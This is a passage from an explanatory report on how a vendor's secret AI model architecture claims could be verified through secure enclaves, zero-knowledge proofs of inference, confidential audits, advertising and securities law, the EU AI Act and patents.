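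If the architecture stays hidden, attestation doesn't show what it is. In the prototype, the code that runs the model can be public, with only the weights secret. Wexcombe would want to encrypt its uploaded code too. Outsiders would then learn that the same secret program ran in the test and in the live service, but not whether it contains attention.

Instead of a quiz, the test program could feed Plover inputs of increasing length, count the operations and publish only the totals. If the enclave has no network connection, Plover can't pass the work to another service or secretly spread long inputs over eight chips. This test would provide good evidence of linear scaling, and Wexcombe wouldn't have to reveal any code. The main obstacle is that a large model with million-token inputs would probably need several graphics chips, and enclaves couldn't span several chips when Schnabl and colleagues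 wrote.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular answer came from the weights the vendor committed to. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts currently deter a provider from silently switching to a cheaper model.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a transformer's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a vendor multiplies A by B and reports the result C:

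| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Correct C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| False C | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

The checker can test C without repeating the multiplication by picking two random numbers, say r = (3, 2). Multiplying B by r gives (27, 37), and multiplying A by that gives (101, 229). The correct C times r is also (101, 229), but the false C gives (101, 231), which doesn't match. The check would miss this error only if the second random number were zero. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than the usual way of computing C.

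This check still requires seeing the matrices. Modern proofs use a related technique, the sumcheck protocol, to reduce the whole calculation to a few values that the vendor can prove are consistent with its commitment. The random numbers come from hashing the vendor's results, so the vendor can't know them until it has fixed those results.

### From minutes to seconds

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presented one of the first systems of this kind for large language models. According to the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, it handles up to 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes per inference and keeps the parameters private. *DiFR* (2025) reports that for Llama 2 13B, committing to the weights took 986 seconds and proving one run took 803 seconds.

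The estimate repeated in *DiFR*, that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days to prove, is too pessimistic. A prover doesn't have to treat each token as a separate run because, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, the model can process the whole answer in a single pass once it exists.

The systems released since then are much faster:

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
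| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Model | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) |
| Proving time | 803 s for one run | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Song calls it the most efficient full proof system known. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or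 21 seconds on one.

Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model normally. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, a 1,024-token request would cost about 0.6 cents to prove. That is a small cost for a legal opinion, but it is about 150 times what TypeSafe charges for the same number of input tokens.

FlashProve works on finished requests, so a vendor would only have to prove the few answers that customers pick at random afterwards. If a vendor used a cheaper model for 20% of its answers, the chance that 50 random checks would all miss it is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

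Attestable, a verification startup that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, may have a faster prover. It reports 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, which would beat FlashProve per active parameter. But noze points out that the company hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the benchmarks. Outsiders therefore had to take its results on trust, as they did with TypeSafe's claims.

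### What the proofs leave out

These proofs cover an exact calculation in whole numbers, while vendors normally serve models with rounded decimal arithmetic. Converting a model to whole numbers changes it slightly. Solberg found that the converted version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Many of the mismatches are probably cases where two tokens were almost equally likely. Still, the proofs would apply to what customers get only if Wexcombe served the converted model.

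A valid proof may also cover less than a customer expects. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks only the one token that follows the text, and that a reply the provider has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, but each proof leaks a little about the weights. About 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights, so Sable suits only open models.

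Methods that check only a random sample of the calculation need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a full run in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of Llama 2 7B, but each of its proofs includes some of the model's weights. Song's system hides the weights and works with ordinary arithmetic, but at its default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.

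*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for overseeing deployed AI, found in September that none of the four vendors it examined sold zero-knowledge proofs. It describes the cost at frontier scale as far beyond what is commercially viable. FlashProve reduces that cost, but not enough to make the proofs commercially viable at that scale.

### Does the architecture stay secret?

A cryptographic proof usually doesn't hide the model's architecture. To check the proof, the customer's program needs the equations that should hold, and in efficient systems these follow the model's layers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that many such systems reveal the architecture even when they hide the weights, and that hiding it makes proofs more complex and rules out some optimizations. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes a hidden architecture as a potential feature of the field. Song lists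 depth, width and the form of attention among the things to protect, but leaves hiding the differences between architectures for later work.

If Wexcombe publishes the model's structure and hides only the weights, a zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a model with a fixed-size memory and no attention. If it also hides the structure, the proof shows only that the answer came from the same secret model as before.

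In theory, Wexcombe could still prove that a hidden program produced the answer within a stated number of steps. If the proof allows no outside hints, that number is an upper limit on the computation, whatever hardware Wexcombe uses. Proofs at several lengths would support the scaling claim.

Current systems can't do this at useful sequence lengths. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, and Solberg's longest test used 16,384, both well short of the lengths at which attention dominates a transformer's computation. Attention does noticeably increase proving time at shorter lengths, however. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384, the same total number of tokens.

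Claims about a model's behaviour are the easiest to prove. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combine proofs of a model's outputs over a dataset into a certificate for its score, so that customers don't have to trust a closed vendor's reported results. At FlashProve's speed, proving a model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one chip. Someone other than Wexcombe should choose the questions after Wexcombe has committed to the model.

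Proving that the new architecture deserves credit for a model's performance is much harder, because an ablation requires proofs of two training runs. Sun's group reports that proving each update takes about one minute for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 updates would take about 69 days, and the comparison requires two such proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient method for language models. But even proofs of both runs wouldn't show that the vendor had tuned the baseline as carefully as its own design.

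### Inspection under a confidentiality agreement

An auditor can avoid most of these limits by simply looking at the design. Wexcombe would give the auditor access to its systems, and the auditor would promise not to reveal what it saw. The access has to match the claim:

| Claim | What the auditor needs | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The weights, the serving code and known chips | Count operations and measure times up to the advertised length |
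| Mechanism | The source code and the system that builds the live service | Follow every operation, build the service from source and compare it with the one customers use |
| Novelty | The source code and the research literature | Look for earlier designs that work the same way |
| Credit | The training code, data and computing time | Train versions with and without the new part |

Reading the code isn't enough to verify the mechanism claim, because the live service may run something else. The auditor also has to build the program from the code it reviewed and publish the program's hash. Secure hardware could then show customers that the live service runs the program with that hash.

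Showing that the design deserves credit for the model's results takes the most work, but a small ablation is affordable and would be better than none. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 1.2 billion weights and 23 billion training tokens, the size that Zhao and colleagues used to test changes to the transformer, therefore needs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would take 115 hours. Training Plover's design and an ordinary transformer three times each would take 690 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at $2.50 per hour.

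The public would still have to trust the auditor, whose statement that the design is new would also lack published evidence. Wexcombe probably chose the auditor and pays for the audit, and the confidentiality agreement may prevent the auditor from explaining a doubtful judgment. Nobody else can repeat the inspection to catch an honest mistake, such as missing an obscure 2021 paper that describes the same memory.

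It would help if Wexcombe agreed in advance that the auditor will publish its verdict whatever it is, and if large customers chose a second auditor. If both auditors had to answer the same written questions, such as "Does any operation compare all pairs of tokens?", their answers would be easier to interpret than a general endorsement.

### Advertising and securities law

US advertising law requires companies to have evidence for objective claims before they make them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described this "reasonable basis" requirement in a 1984 policy statement. A company that says tests prove its claim must have those tests. "Revolutionary" is normally too vague to count as an objective claim, but "costs a tenth of what rivals charge" and "the first model without attention" are objective.

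The rule doesn't require companies to publish their evidence. But the FTC can demand internal documents, which no customer can do.

In April 2025, the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, barely better than chance. The complaint also alleged that Workado claimed to have trained the model on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, although it worked well only on academic writing. Workado settled, and the final order in August barred it from making such accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

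Anyone with enough labelled texts could have found the 53% figure. The allegation about training is closer to a claim about architecture, because it concerns how the company made the product. A regulator could use the same rule against a false claim about a model's design. But it would first have to decide to investigate, and the advertisement may have run for years by then.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto hadn't disclosed that its early units ran on another company's speech recognition technology. Presto later said its own version eliminated the need for human order-taking, although most orders still needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

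API tests tend to miss facts like Presto's undisclosed supplier, since customers got their orders taken regardless of who supplied the technology. US rules against securities fraud also cover private companies, so a startup that misleads its investors about a new architecture takes a legal risk even if it publishes nothing. This risk makes outright fabrication less likely, but it does less to deter exaggeration because words like "new" can be interpreted loosely.

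### What the EU's AI Office can ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of an architecture. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the architecture, the number of parameters, and the key design choices and the reasons for them. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this requirement in place.

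The public can't see the file, and officials have to protect trade secrets in it. Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products are entitled to some documentation, including a description of the architecture, but trade secrets are protected there too. A description may be very short. The form in the EU's code of practice calls for a general description and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. The European Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, but it would do so to check compliance or investigate serious risks, not to settle a marketing dispute.

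The duty may not cover either of the 2026 launches. Guidelines from 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Jev generates none of these. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SubQ's extra training on about a trillion tokens may fall below that threshold, because developers often train open frontier models on more than ten trillion.

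### Patents

A patent requires the inventor to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the inventor gets the right to exclude others from using it until 20 years after filing. Google received a US patent on the transformer in 2019, two years after its researchers published the paper describing it.

Patents are also the only legal route that includes a check for novelty. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, and rejects an invention that one of them already describes or makes obvious. But the examiner can't search other companies' secret code. A patent doesn't show that the invention performs as well as its owner says. It doesn't show that a particular product uses the invention either, since Wexcombe, for example, could patent a fixed-size memory and sell an ordinary transformer.

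Secrecy may still seem better than a patent, because a patent on an architecture is hard to enforce. If a rival copied Plover's memory design and offered it only through an API, Wexcombe would have as much trouble proving the copying as outsiders now have checking Wexcombe's claim.

The choice also has a deadline in the US, where an inventor who commercially exploits an invention, even in secret, generally has to file within a year or lose the right to a patent. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing. A company that started selling access to a new design in September 2026 would therefore have to file by September 2027 to patent it, and outsiders could normally read the application by March 2029.

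### Which claims can each route reach?

| Route | Behaviour | Scaling | Mechanism | Novelty | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No | No | No | Only a date | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes, if the model fits | Only if the code is public or an auditor has read it | No | Only if the training also runs in an enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for short inputs | In theory | If the vendor publishes the structure | No | Only for tiny models so far |
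| Confidential audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against published work | Yes, with retraining |
| AI Act documentation | Vendor's own results | No | Vendor's own description | No | No |
| Patent | No | No | A description that may not match the product | Against published work | No |

Advertising and securities law could in principle apply to all five kinds of claim, but only if the vendor stated them as facts and an agency or court investigated them.

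Wexcombe's best option is probably to combine three checks. An auditor reads the code, runs a small ablation and publishes the program's hash. An enclave then shows that customers get that program, and a public test measures its speed and accuracy at several lengths. Customers would have to trust the auditor and the chipmaker, but they would no longer have to rely on Wexcombe's word alone.

None of the technical routes can prove novelty, because novelty depends on what others have built. A cryptographic proof or a signed statement covers a particular calculation on particular files, so it can't show that nobody else has built the same thing as Plover. Wexcombe could prove that its secret design differs from each of 500 published ones, but people would first have to agree on what counts as a difference, and the list could still omit a matching design. Commitments make novelty even harder for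 Wexcombe to establish, because any rival that committed to a similar design in 2024 could reveal it tomorrow and show that Plover wasn't the first.
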